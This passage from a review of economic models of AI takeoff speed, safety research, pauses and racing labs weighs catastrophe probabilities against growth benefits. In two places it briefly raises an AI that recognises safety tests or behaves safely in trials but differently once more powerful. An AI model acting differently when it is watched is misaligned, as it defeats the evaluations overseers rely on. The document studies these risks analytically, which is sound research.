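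Safety research lowers both by building a stock of *safety knowledge*, S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Adding about 0.7 to S halves the hazard.

The thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency from the growth equation shows how much the distinction matters. It takes 21 years when the total elasticity E is 0.7, 6.3 years when E is 1, and 2.7 years when E is 1.3. The hazards in the table are invented, and the danger is assumed to end once efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

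| Probability of catastrophe | E = 0.7 | E = 1 | E = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard of 1 percent a year | 19% | 6% | 3% |
| State hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and doubles after each tenfold gain | 47% | 14% | 4% |
| Step hazard of 0.2 per unit of log efficiency, no safety knowledge | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The same step hazard, with knowledge growing by 0.2 a year | 42% | 54% | 63% |

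In the first row, only the duration T matters. The cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ 0.01 dt = 0.01 × T

which gives 0.21, 0.063 and 0.027. Faster growth looks safer because there is less time for something to go wrong. Making the state hazard rise with capability strengthens this result. When growth fades, the world spends most of the 21 years at the highest and most dangerous levels, whereas accelerating growth passes through them in a few months.

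For the step hazard, let a be the natural logarithm of efficiency, which rises from 0 to 6.9 during a thousandfold gain. The hazard per year is 0.2 times the speed at which a rises, reduced by whatever knowledge has built up by then. Adding this up over time is the same as adding it up over a:

H = ∫ 0.2 × e^(−0.2 × t(a)) da, from a = 0 to 6.9

Here t(a) is the number of years it takes to reach a. Without safety knowledge, the exponential factor disappears and H is 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.38 at any speed, so the probability is the same across the third row.

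With knowledge included, speed matters again, but this time faster growth is more dangerous. If E is 1, t(a) is a divided by the growth rate of 1.10, and the integral is 1.10 × (1 − e^(−0.2 × 6.3)), or 0.79. The other two cases need numerical integration, which gives 0.55 for the slow case and 0.98 for the fast one. By the end of the slow case, 21 years of research have removed 98.5 percent of the danger of each further gain, compared with only 41 percent after 2.7 years in the fast case.

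Two people can therefore agree on every number in the growth equation and still disagree about whether faster growth makes catastrophe more likely. Real AI systems presumably carry both kinds of hazard. If we combine the 1 percent state hazard with the step hazard and let knowledge reduce both, the probabilities of catastrophe are 45, 56 and 63 percent, from slowest to fastest growth, so faster growth is still more dangerous. The state hazard would have to be about 15 percent a year for the slowest and fastest cases to be equally dangerous.

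### Gan's equations

Gan builds these components into a model of a single AI lab, in a series of preprints from October and November 2026. Three equations do most of the work:

Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

Ṡ = yield × y(s)

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

The first is the growth equation. F is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period. K is the lab's compute, x is the share of that compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is how productive an AI of capability F makes that research.

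The second equation describes safety knowledge. The yield is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds when the lab spends its usual 5 percent of compute on it. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this for other shares:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half comes from compute dedicated to safety research, which has steeply diminishing returns. Raising safety research's share of the lab's compute 20-fold, to 100%, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

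In the third equation, h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the pace Ḟ gives a danger per month. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. If progress stops, Ḟ is zero and the step hazard adds nothing, but the state hazard of the existing AI remains.

Adding up the hazard over capability instead of time gives the same accounting as in the thousandfold example. Without safety knowledge,

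H = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF, from F = 0 to 1

Slower progress raises the first integral and leaves the second unchanged. Slowing down can therefore only add danger in this model unless something useful happens in the extra time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes knowledge in the integral, which creates a trade-off. An extra month reduces all future hazard by a fixed percentage but adds a month of exposure to the current AI.

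### The scenario and where its numbers come from

To get probabilities out of these equations, Gan needs numbers for them.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
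| Share of the full-speed hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Division between state and step hazard at full speed | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Safety yield | 8.3% of later hazard removed per month | Fitted to the 40% |

None of these numbers is a measurement, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The papers are preprints and may not have been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output.

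At full speed, capability takes 15.1 months to reach the halfway point, so three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. The hazard rate rises about 255-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, because each unit of capability becomes nine times as dangerous and progress becomes 28 times as fast. If the hazard stayed at its final level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 70 percent.

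The danger comes so late partly because AI speeds up AI research. If we remove this tenfold speed-up from the equations but keep the 18 months, capability reaches the halfway point after 11.2 months, and the same three quarters of the hazard is spread over nearly seven months. A government that waits for clear signs of danger would then have more than twice as long to respond.

The 40 percent figure determines how productive safety research is. Gan represents the AI Futures Project's system of risk caps as a 12-month pause at the very start, during which the lab's compute doesn't grow and safety research continues as usual. The yield then has to satisfy

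0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.511

At full speed, the cumulative hazard is 1.386. A year of extra safety research multiplies this by 0.356. Waiting that year with the initial AI adds only 0.018, because that AI has a low state hazard. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

This model is therefore not evidence that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, because its yield is calibrated to produce that reduction. Gan also acknowledges that turning the risk caps into a pause is a modelling assumption, since the AI Futures Project's figure was about a different policy. If that figure had been 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give a yield of 3.6 percent a month, less than half the value in the scenario. Results that depend on safety research would then be much less encouraging.

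The 75 percent already reflects the safety research the lab does at full speed. By the end of the 18 months, this research has divided the hazard by 4.7. If the research achieved nothing and the underlying hazards were the same, the probability of catastrophe would be 99.6 percent.

### A slower takeoff

Eighteen months may be too short for this period. According to Gan, the AI Futures Model's published forecasts of its length have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

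Gan reruns the model with a 36-month takeoff period, keeping the 75 and 40 percent figures and refitting the rest of the model to them. The fitted yield barely changes, from 8.3 to 8.1 percent a month. Because the lab now has twice as long to build up protection, the final AI's state hazard before any safety knowledge has to rise from 2.8 to 9.1 a month to keep the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent. Capability reaches the halfway point after about 32 months, so the most dangerous stretch lengthens only from about three months to four.

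The rerun is a useful check on comparisons between policies, but it can't show whether a slower takeoff is safer, because it fixes the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent. To test this, we can keep the hazards and safety yield from the 18-month scenario and slow research until the takeoff lasts 36 months. Gan's equations then give the following probabilities. In the cases without useful safety research, we rescale the hazards so that the 18-month probability is still 75 percent.

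| Source of the hazard at full speed | 18 months | 36 months, fitted safety yield | 36 months, safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only step hazard | 75% | 28% | 75% |
| Half state, half step (the scenario) | 75% | 35% | 82% |
| Only state hazard | 75% | 40% | 87% |

The same slowdown more than halves the risk in one case and increases it in another. The result here depends much more on how productive safety research is than on how the hazard divides between state and step. With the fitted yield, a slower takeoff is safer even if all the hazard is state hazard, which accumulates over time. Before any reduction from safety knowledge, the state hazard is about 1,200 times as high at the end of this takeoff as at the start, so extra time lets the lab build up protection before the most dangerous part. In the thousandfold example, the state hazard is constant and a slower path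 only adds exposure, so fast growth would be safer even if safety research reduced the hazard.

The 40 percent judgment is the only input that determines the yield, so someone who doubts it has good reason to doubt that a slower takeoff would help this much.

### A lower starting risk

Gan contrasts the 75 percent with lower estimates, including one by the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Samotsvety's allows for the possibility that no such AI is built by then, while the 75 percent covers one takeoff at full speed.

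Gan reruns the scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. If the year's pause again cuts the cumulative hazard by about 63 percent, a starting risk of 25 percent falls to 10 percent, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also reports. By the same arithmetic, 10 percent falls to about 4 percent, and 5 percent to about 2 percent.

The pause removes a larger share of the risk when the starting risk is low. It removes more than 60 percent of a 5 percent risk but a bit less than half of a 75 percent risk, although the proportional cut in hazard is the same. At 75 percent, the cumulative hazard is so high that much of the reduction only removes further danger where catastrophe was already likely.

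With the fitted yield, the slower, 36-month takeoff also still lowers the probability of catastrophe, from 25 percent to about 8 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, the slower takeoff still raises it, to 30 percent.

These reruns multiply every hazard by the same factor, so it isn't surprising that the comparisons still hold. They don't cover the different reasons someone might have for thinking the risk is low. Believing that AI systems are naturally easy to control does suggest smaller hazards at every level. But someone who thinks the systems are dangerous and that safety research works very well would need a higher yield from that research, which makes extra time worth more than these reruns imply.

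### Whether safety knowledge carries over

We have so far assumed that a month of safety research protects every later AI as well as it protects the one researchers studied. This is optimistic. For example, a safety test that works on an AI that can't recognise it may fail on one that can.

Gan examines this by adding a loss term to the equation for knowledge:

Ṡ = yield × y(s) − d × Ḟ × S

The constant d determines how quickly old knowledge becomes useless as capability rises. If d is 0.69, half of the knowledge from the start of the takeoff still works at the end. Knowledge doesn't decay during a pause, because the loss depends on progress rather than on time.

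If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability research compute into safety research, it learns 2.2 times as fast as usual during that time. The pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if all the knowledge carries over, and to 31 percent if only half does.

Stronger AI might also make safety research more productive, and Gan tests this together with the loss of knowledge. If the yield triples over the takeoff and half the knowledge carries over, the same early pause leaves a risk of 30 percent, and the result is about the same for a 36-month takeoff. The higher yield does little for this pause, because all the extra learning happens at the beginning, when the yield is still low. (It may then be better to pause later, which is a question about choosing a pace.)

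If half of the existing knowledge in the thousandfold example becomes useless with every tenfold gain in efficiency, the step-hazard probabilities rise from 42, 54 and 63 percent to 50, 63 and 69 percent. Faster growth is still more dangerous, and the gap between the slowest and fastest cases shrinks only from 21 to 19 percentage points. If no knowledge survived, the speed of growth would make no difference, and all three probabilities would return to 75 percent.

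Imperfect transfer weakens the case for extra time but doesn't reverse it unless very little carries over or the state hazard is high. Nobody knows how much carries over, and the amount may vary between kinds of research, which a single constant can't represent.

### Whether the danger ends with the takeoff

The other assumption, about when to stop counting danger, is harder to defend. Gan stops when the takeoff period ends, and the thousandfold example stops when efficiency has risen a thousandfold. The fast case therefore includes 2.7 years of danger and the slow case 21 years, although the resulting AI is still present in the fast case for the remaining 18 years.

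If we count state hazard for 21 years in all three cases, the advantage of fast growth disappears. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the probability of catastrophe is 19 percent in all three. If the hazard doubles after each tenfold gain and then stays at its final level of 4 percent a year, the probabilities are 47, 52 and 54 percent, from slowest to fastest growth. Faster growth is slightly more dangerous because it spends more of the 21 years at the higher hazard levels. The earlier figures for this hazard were 47, 14 and 4 percent, so nearly all of the apparent safety of fast growth came from assuming that the hazard would end.

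Gan assumes that the danger ends because an AI still under control could help to control its successors, but it would have to do so quickly. Even after allowing for safety knowledge, the state hazard is 0.60 per month at the end of the full-speed takeoff. If it then fell by 8.3 percent per month as safety research continued, the cumulative hazard after the takeoff would be 0.60/0.086, or about 7. That is five times the hazard of the takeoff itself and would make catastrophe practically certain.

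Gan tests versions in which danger continues after the takeoff, but rescales the hazards so that the total probability of catastrophe at full speed remains 75 percent. In one version, a quarter of the hazard comes after the takeoff. In another, the whole state hazard continues but fades as knowledge grows, so about five sixths of the hazard comes after the takeoff. In both versions, a year's pause for safety research at the best time lowers the probability of catastrophe by 54 to 56 percentage points, compared with 55 in the original scenario.

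With the total risk held fixed, the benefit of the pause is therefore not very sensitive to when the danger ends. Knowledge gained during the pause also protects against whatever comes later. But the total risk is extremely sensitive to when the danger ends, and the rescaling hides this. The tests assume that safety research keeps reducing the hazard indefinitely. If some constant hazard remained, however small, the probability of catastrophe would keep rising towards 100 percent.

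When there is more than one developer, the assumption about when the danger ends has to cover every developer's AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that race at full speed. The probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if the danger ends everywhere as soon as the first country completes its takeoff, for example because it uses its AI to protect both countries. The probability is 99 percent if the second country's takeoff also continues to completion.

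## Choosing a pace of development under risk

A modeller who recommends a pace of development has to weigh the probability of catastrophe against the benefits of AI if it goes well. The models in this section assume a single decision-maker, usually a planner who acts for everybody and has no rivals. Their recommendations range from never starting to launching immediately. Much of the difference comes from how the modellers value people's lives, and less than one might expect comes from how fast they assume AI will improve.

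### How much risk growth can justify

Charles Jones, whose 1995 research equation underlies many models of AI progress, set out the basic trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024. In the working paper's first model, a planner decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a percentage g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone.

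To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption, v. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6. One more year of AI costs δ × v and gains g, which means the planner should continue until

v = g/δ

Jones sets g at 10 percent, a deliberately high figure that gives AI the benefit of the doubt, and tries two values of δ that he calls "completely made up". With the first, 1 percent, the planner stops when v reaches 10. It rises from 6 as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive is worth more money. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Let c be consumption relative to today's:

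- If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is about 55. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.
- If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent probability of extinction.

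If δ is 2 percent instead, g/δ is only 5. That is already below 6, so neither planner should ever switch the AI on.

Utility with a γ of 2 has a ceiling. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better. Jones's second model uses this to ask how much risk an economic singularity would justify. The whole risk now comes at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner discounts the future at 2 percent, half of which is mortality. With γ at 2, welfare without AI is

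7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With unlimited consumption from the first day, it is 7/0.02, or 350. The largest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

The table applies the same equations to other growth rates.

| Yearly growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 2, AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 4% | 13% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |
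| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 30% |
| Unlimited at once | 100% | 7.1% | 30% |

The risk a planner with logarithmic utility would accept depends greatly on whether AI leads to explosive growth. Such a planner would take any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. With a γ of 2, assuming explosive growth changes the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points.

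Longer lives have a much larger effect on how much risk is acceptable. An AI that halved mortality without raising growth would justify a 26 percent risk of extinction. Jones explains that lower mortality and existential risk are measured in the same units, so lower mortality doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects AI to produce great wealth but few medical advances should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects the reverse.

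Jones acknowledges that both models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the analysis to decisions about pausing. An error in Houlden's original code made it return a local optimum instead of the global one. The corrected code, released in 2025, shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### When faster growth shortens the danger

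Jones assumes that the planner can avoid existential risk completely by refusing AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops this assumption. If existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, already carries some hazard, stopping development leaves that hazard in place. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. Civilisation can last only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and faster progress makes that happen sooner.

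The hazard might fall as people get richer because safety is a luxury good. In one model, each new technology is more dangerous than the last, but society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Poor societies adopt new technologies without doing this. As people get richer, they lose less by giving up consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend more on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer (γ above 1), the hazard rises at first but then falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving forever.

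Growth then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Expecting a richer future also gives people a reason to take more care now. None of this requires the planner to care much about distant generations.

In the 2024 draft's simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has roughly a 65 percent chance of surviving. A sudden jump that brings technology forward by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. The jump would therefore do more harm than good if it carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe itself, and most estimates of the risk from a rapid AI takeoff are well above that.

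Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step hazard. Without a policy response, doubling the pace of development leaves total risk unchanged if it exactly doubles the yearly hazard, and raises total risk if it more than doubles the hazard. A good policy response can still make faster development the safer choice, especially if one safety measure protects against several new technologies at once. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many risky experiments are under way.

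A revised version from December 2025 states the result as a risk-minimising growth rate, which is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, slowing down reduces both consumption and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate is finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

This argument is difficult to apply to AI because it is about speeding up all technology equally. The 2024 draft includes an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. In that example, civilisation may survive if technology grows slower than linearly, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster. An intelligence explosion could closely resemble this, with AI research speeding up while legislatures and safety institutions keep their old pace.

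### How long to wait for safety

A planner who intends to build superintelligence eventually still has to decide when. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk of launching AI with the background risk of waiting. Let p be the chance that an AI launched now causes a catastrophe, and h the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation first. For a planner who cares only about long-term survival, another year is worth waiting as long as

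(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > h

Suppose p is 20 percent and a year of safety research would cut it to 18 percent. The chance of a successful launch would then rise from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. If h is 0.1 percent, waiting is clearly worthwhile. The planner should launch once the proportional gain from another year of research has fallen to h. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to launch at a risk of a few percent.

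Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, so their background risk is ordinary death, at about 2.5 percent a year. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Given only the choice between launching now and never launching, they would gain life expectancy if

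(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97 percent. The limit is that high because the assumed lifespan is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

When launching later is also an option, the condition is much stricter. Let m₀ be yearly mortality before superintelligence and m₁ mortality afterwards. Waiting then pays as long as

yearly fall in p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

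If the risk p starts at 20 percent, safety research has to lower it by at least 1.9 percentage points a year to justify a delay. The table shows the best delay for both planners at this starting risk, using invented rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for long-term survival (h = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of its current level | None | 79 years |
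| 10 percent | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

For people alive today, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, as Bostrom also finds. Waiting is nearly useless when progress is slow, and further waiting soon becomes unnecessary when it is fast. The two planners agree on all the facts, but they disagree most when progress is slow, where one wouldn't wait at all and the other would wait for most of a century.

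Bostrom's overall advice for many settings is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Gan's model can test this, because it lets a lab pause at any point during the takeoff. The value of a month's pause, measured in cumulative hazard avoided, is

m × A − w

A is the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the state hazard of the current AI during that month. With the usual amount of safety research, a month at the start of the 18-month takeoff is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the current AI is dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to make safer.

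In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to begin a pause is therefore the start of the takeoff. It moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of early safety knowledge becomes useless by the end. Under those assumptions, a 12-month pause beginning at month 9.2 leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent if it begins at the start. Tripled productivity alone doesn't change the best time, and fading knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.1. These results give Bostrom's advice some support, but the gain from waiting is small, and a regulator who waited too long would lose far more.

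### Delay as a way of learning

A planner may also wait to find out how dangerous a technology is. According to Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* shows that delaying adoption can be best when some of the harm is irreversible.

Whether it is better to wait depends partly on whether the damage can be undone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits of 10 a year for ten years, and a 10 percent chance of bringing no benefit and doing damage worth 500. Adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If a year of small trials would reveal whether it is harmful, society could wait and adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. But if society could undo most of the damage, so that the loss is only 50, adopting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is better than waiting.

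Delay is therefore justified only if the harm is irreversible and there is a way to learn about it without full adoption. Gradual adoption works well if limited use reveals dangers that would also appear at full scale. It works less well for an AI that behaves safely in a trial but differently once it has more power, because the trial would be falsely reassuring.

A regulator may not know how quickly evidence about a technology's dangers will arrive or how reliable it will be. Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about those dangers. The guarantee holds even under the least favourable learning process, so the regulator doesn't have to assign probabilities to how learning will go.

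### A risk ceiling with a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan looks for a guarantee against uncertainty about a different quantity, the productivity of safety research. A regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan measures productivity relative to its fitted value, at which safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard per month.

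Meeting the ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. Without any, the state hazard of the final AI would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to reduce it by that factor, which takes ln 57, or about 4.05 units. A lab that devotes all its compute to safety produces 0.236 units a month at the fitted productivity, so it needs at least

4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months

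The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has at most 30 months. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times its fitted value, no rule can meet both requirements. Changing the order of the work doesn't help, because this calculation already assumes that the lab learns as fast as possible every month.

A real policy also has to leave some compute for developing AI. Gan proposes that the lab spend the first 12 months only on safety and then follow its original development path a year late. Compute quadruples during that year, so the lab can repeat the path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and devote the rest to safety. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that minimum, the first year produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months produce another 2.78. The total, 4.74,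 exceeds the earlier calculation's 4.05 because the lab must also protect against the step hazard of its last advance.

Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't establish whether some cleverer rule could keep both promises.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss needed to meet the guarantee. If the regulator knew that productivity was at the fitted value, 7.5 months of initial learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

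Growth assumptions matter much more here than in Jones's model with a γ of 2. If we keep Gan's hazards, ceiling and fitted productivity but shorten the full-speed takeoff to 9 months, only 21 months are available, and the minimum productivity rises from 0.57 to 0.82. With a 36-month takeoff, it falls to 0.36. A rapid intelligence explosion therefore makes it harder to keep both promises, even if the final AI is no more dangerous.

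The starting risk may matter too. Gan finds the same productivity requirements when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, but this is because the ceiling falls along with the hazard. If the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492, the minimum productivity would fall to about 0.35.

A policy can also greatly reduce total risk without keeping the monthly hazard below the ceiling. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month safety pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe to 15 percent, but the hazard in the final month is still about 0.13, more than twice the ceiling. Limiting monthly risk can therefore require a different policy from limiting total risk.

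The guarantee also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it is lost as AI gets stronger, learning first works only if productivity is higher than the fitted value. If the regulator can't rule out a productivity of 0.3, meeting the ceiling could take at least 57 months, a delay of more than three years. The regulator would then have to relax the ceiling or let the deadline pass.

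### Where the disagreements lie

γ affects both how much risk growth can justify and whether growth can lead to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, unlimited consumption would justify a 17 percent risk in Jones's second model, compared with 7.1 percent when γ is 2. A higher γ makes Jones's planner more cautious about AI, but a γ above 1 is also what lets growth lead to safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Someone can therefore think that extra wealth in itself justifies little risk and still support growth because richer societies protect themselves better.

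The discount rate can also move the acceptable risk in either direction. A lower rate gives the future more weight, which makes extinction worse but longer lives more valuable. Jones lowers the rate by 1.45 percentage points, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves it. Part of that rise comes from population growth, because births stay constant while deaths fall. In an example without this population growth or any discounting, Jones still finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

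In Bostrom's setting, discounting usually favours waiting. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay for people alive today from 8 months to 2.6 years, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life they hope to gain. But if life after a successful launch were twice as good, discounting would shorten the best delay from about 6 months to zero, because an impatient person would want the better life to start sooner.

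Whose lives count is harder to settle with data. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. The results are therefore better read as what one moral view implies than as a recommended launch date.

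Even people alive today have different interests. Suppose δ is 2 percent in Jones's first model, so someone with average American consumption should refuse to use the AI. For a person with half that consumption and the same utility function (with γ at 2), v is 2.5. That person would want to run the AI for about 5.4 years and accept a 10 percent risk of extinction. Older and sicker people also have less time to wait for medical advances. A model with a single planner has to average over these differences, which hides how much people would disagree about the pace.

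Whether more time makes AI safer is an empirical question, but nobody has good data on it. Jones leaves it out, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer it by assuming that policy responds sensibly to danger, though they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. Binder, Bostrom and Gan need a specific rate of safety progress, and their recommendations change a lot when that rate changes. A pause in capability research might produce little progress on safety if it also scatters safety teams or denies them access to advanced models, and people would remain exposed to existing dangers in the meantime. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

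## Adding rival companies and governments

A planner without rivals loses only time by slowing down for safety, but a company or government with rivals may also lose the race to someone less careful. Race models calculate how much safety remains under this pressure. Assumptions about intelligence growth affect the results mostly by changing how much a lead is worth and how long it lasts.

### A race between teams

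*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a catastrophe and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, measures how much the team minds losing.

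Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore better whenever s is above Δ/e, and the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the probability of catastrophe is 70 percent. If the teams are level, both choose a safety of 0.

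The table shows other cases under the same rules, with e = 1. Capability matters more when μ is higher, because the differences between teams are then large compared with what a team can gain by skipping safety.

| Probability of catastrophe | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 3 | 5 teams, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
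| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 15% | 50% |
| Every team knows them all | 67% | 83% | 30% | 54% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own. The race is safer when capability plays a larger role, because the leader has more room to be careful. Surprisingly, information never improves safety here and usually reduces it. Teams that know nothing prepare for an average rival, but teams that know they are in a close race cut safety to almost nothing.

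The effect of information on risk depends on how much losing matters to the teams, which the model calls e. With two teams and μ at 1, halving e lowers the risk from 50 percent to zero if no team knows any team's capability, but only from 67 to 42 percent if every team knows them all. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study information and the stakes of losing together for countries. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, they solve for safety choices under different information about national capabilities, and ask how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk.

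Secrecy looks worse when the race goes on for long. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, probably because a firm can't respond when it doesn't see a rival sprint. The race in the table happens only once, so nobody has a chance to respond. Whether to publish capabilities therefore depends on whether rivals can still react to what they learn.

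### Labs competing for a prize

Gan's paper on prizes puts three labs into the takeoff model that earlier gave a single lab a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. A lab that arrives a year before the other two, which arrive together, has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive at the same time.

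If one rule sets the same research share for every lab, an extra month of delay is worthwhile in the model when it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. The threshold is higher for a lab acting alone. Such a lab bears the full loss from its own delay but removes only its own third of the industry's hazard, which triples the threshold to 0.75 percent. It also loses some of its chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. The lab therefore delays only if an extra month reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percent.

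| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

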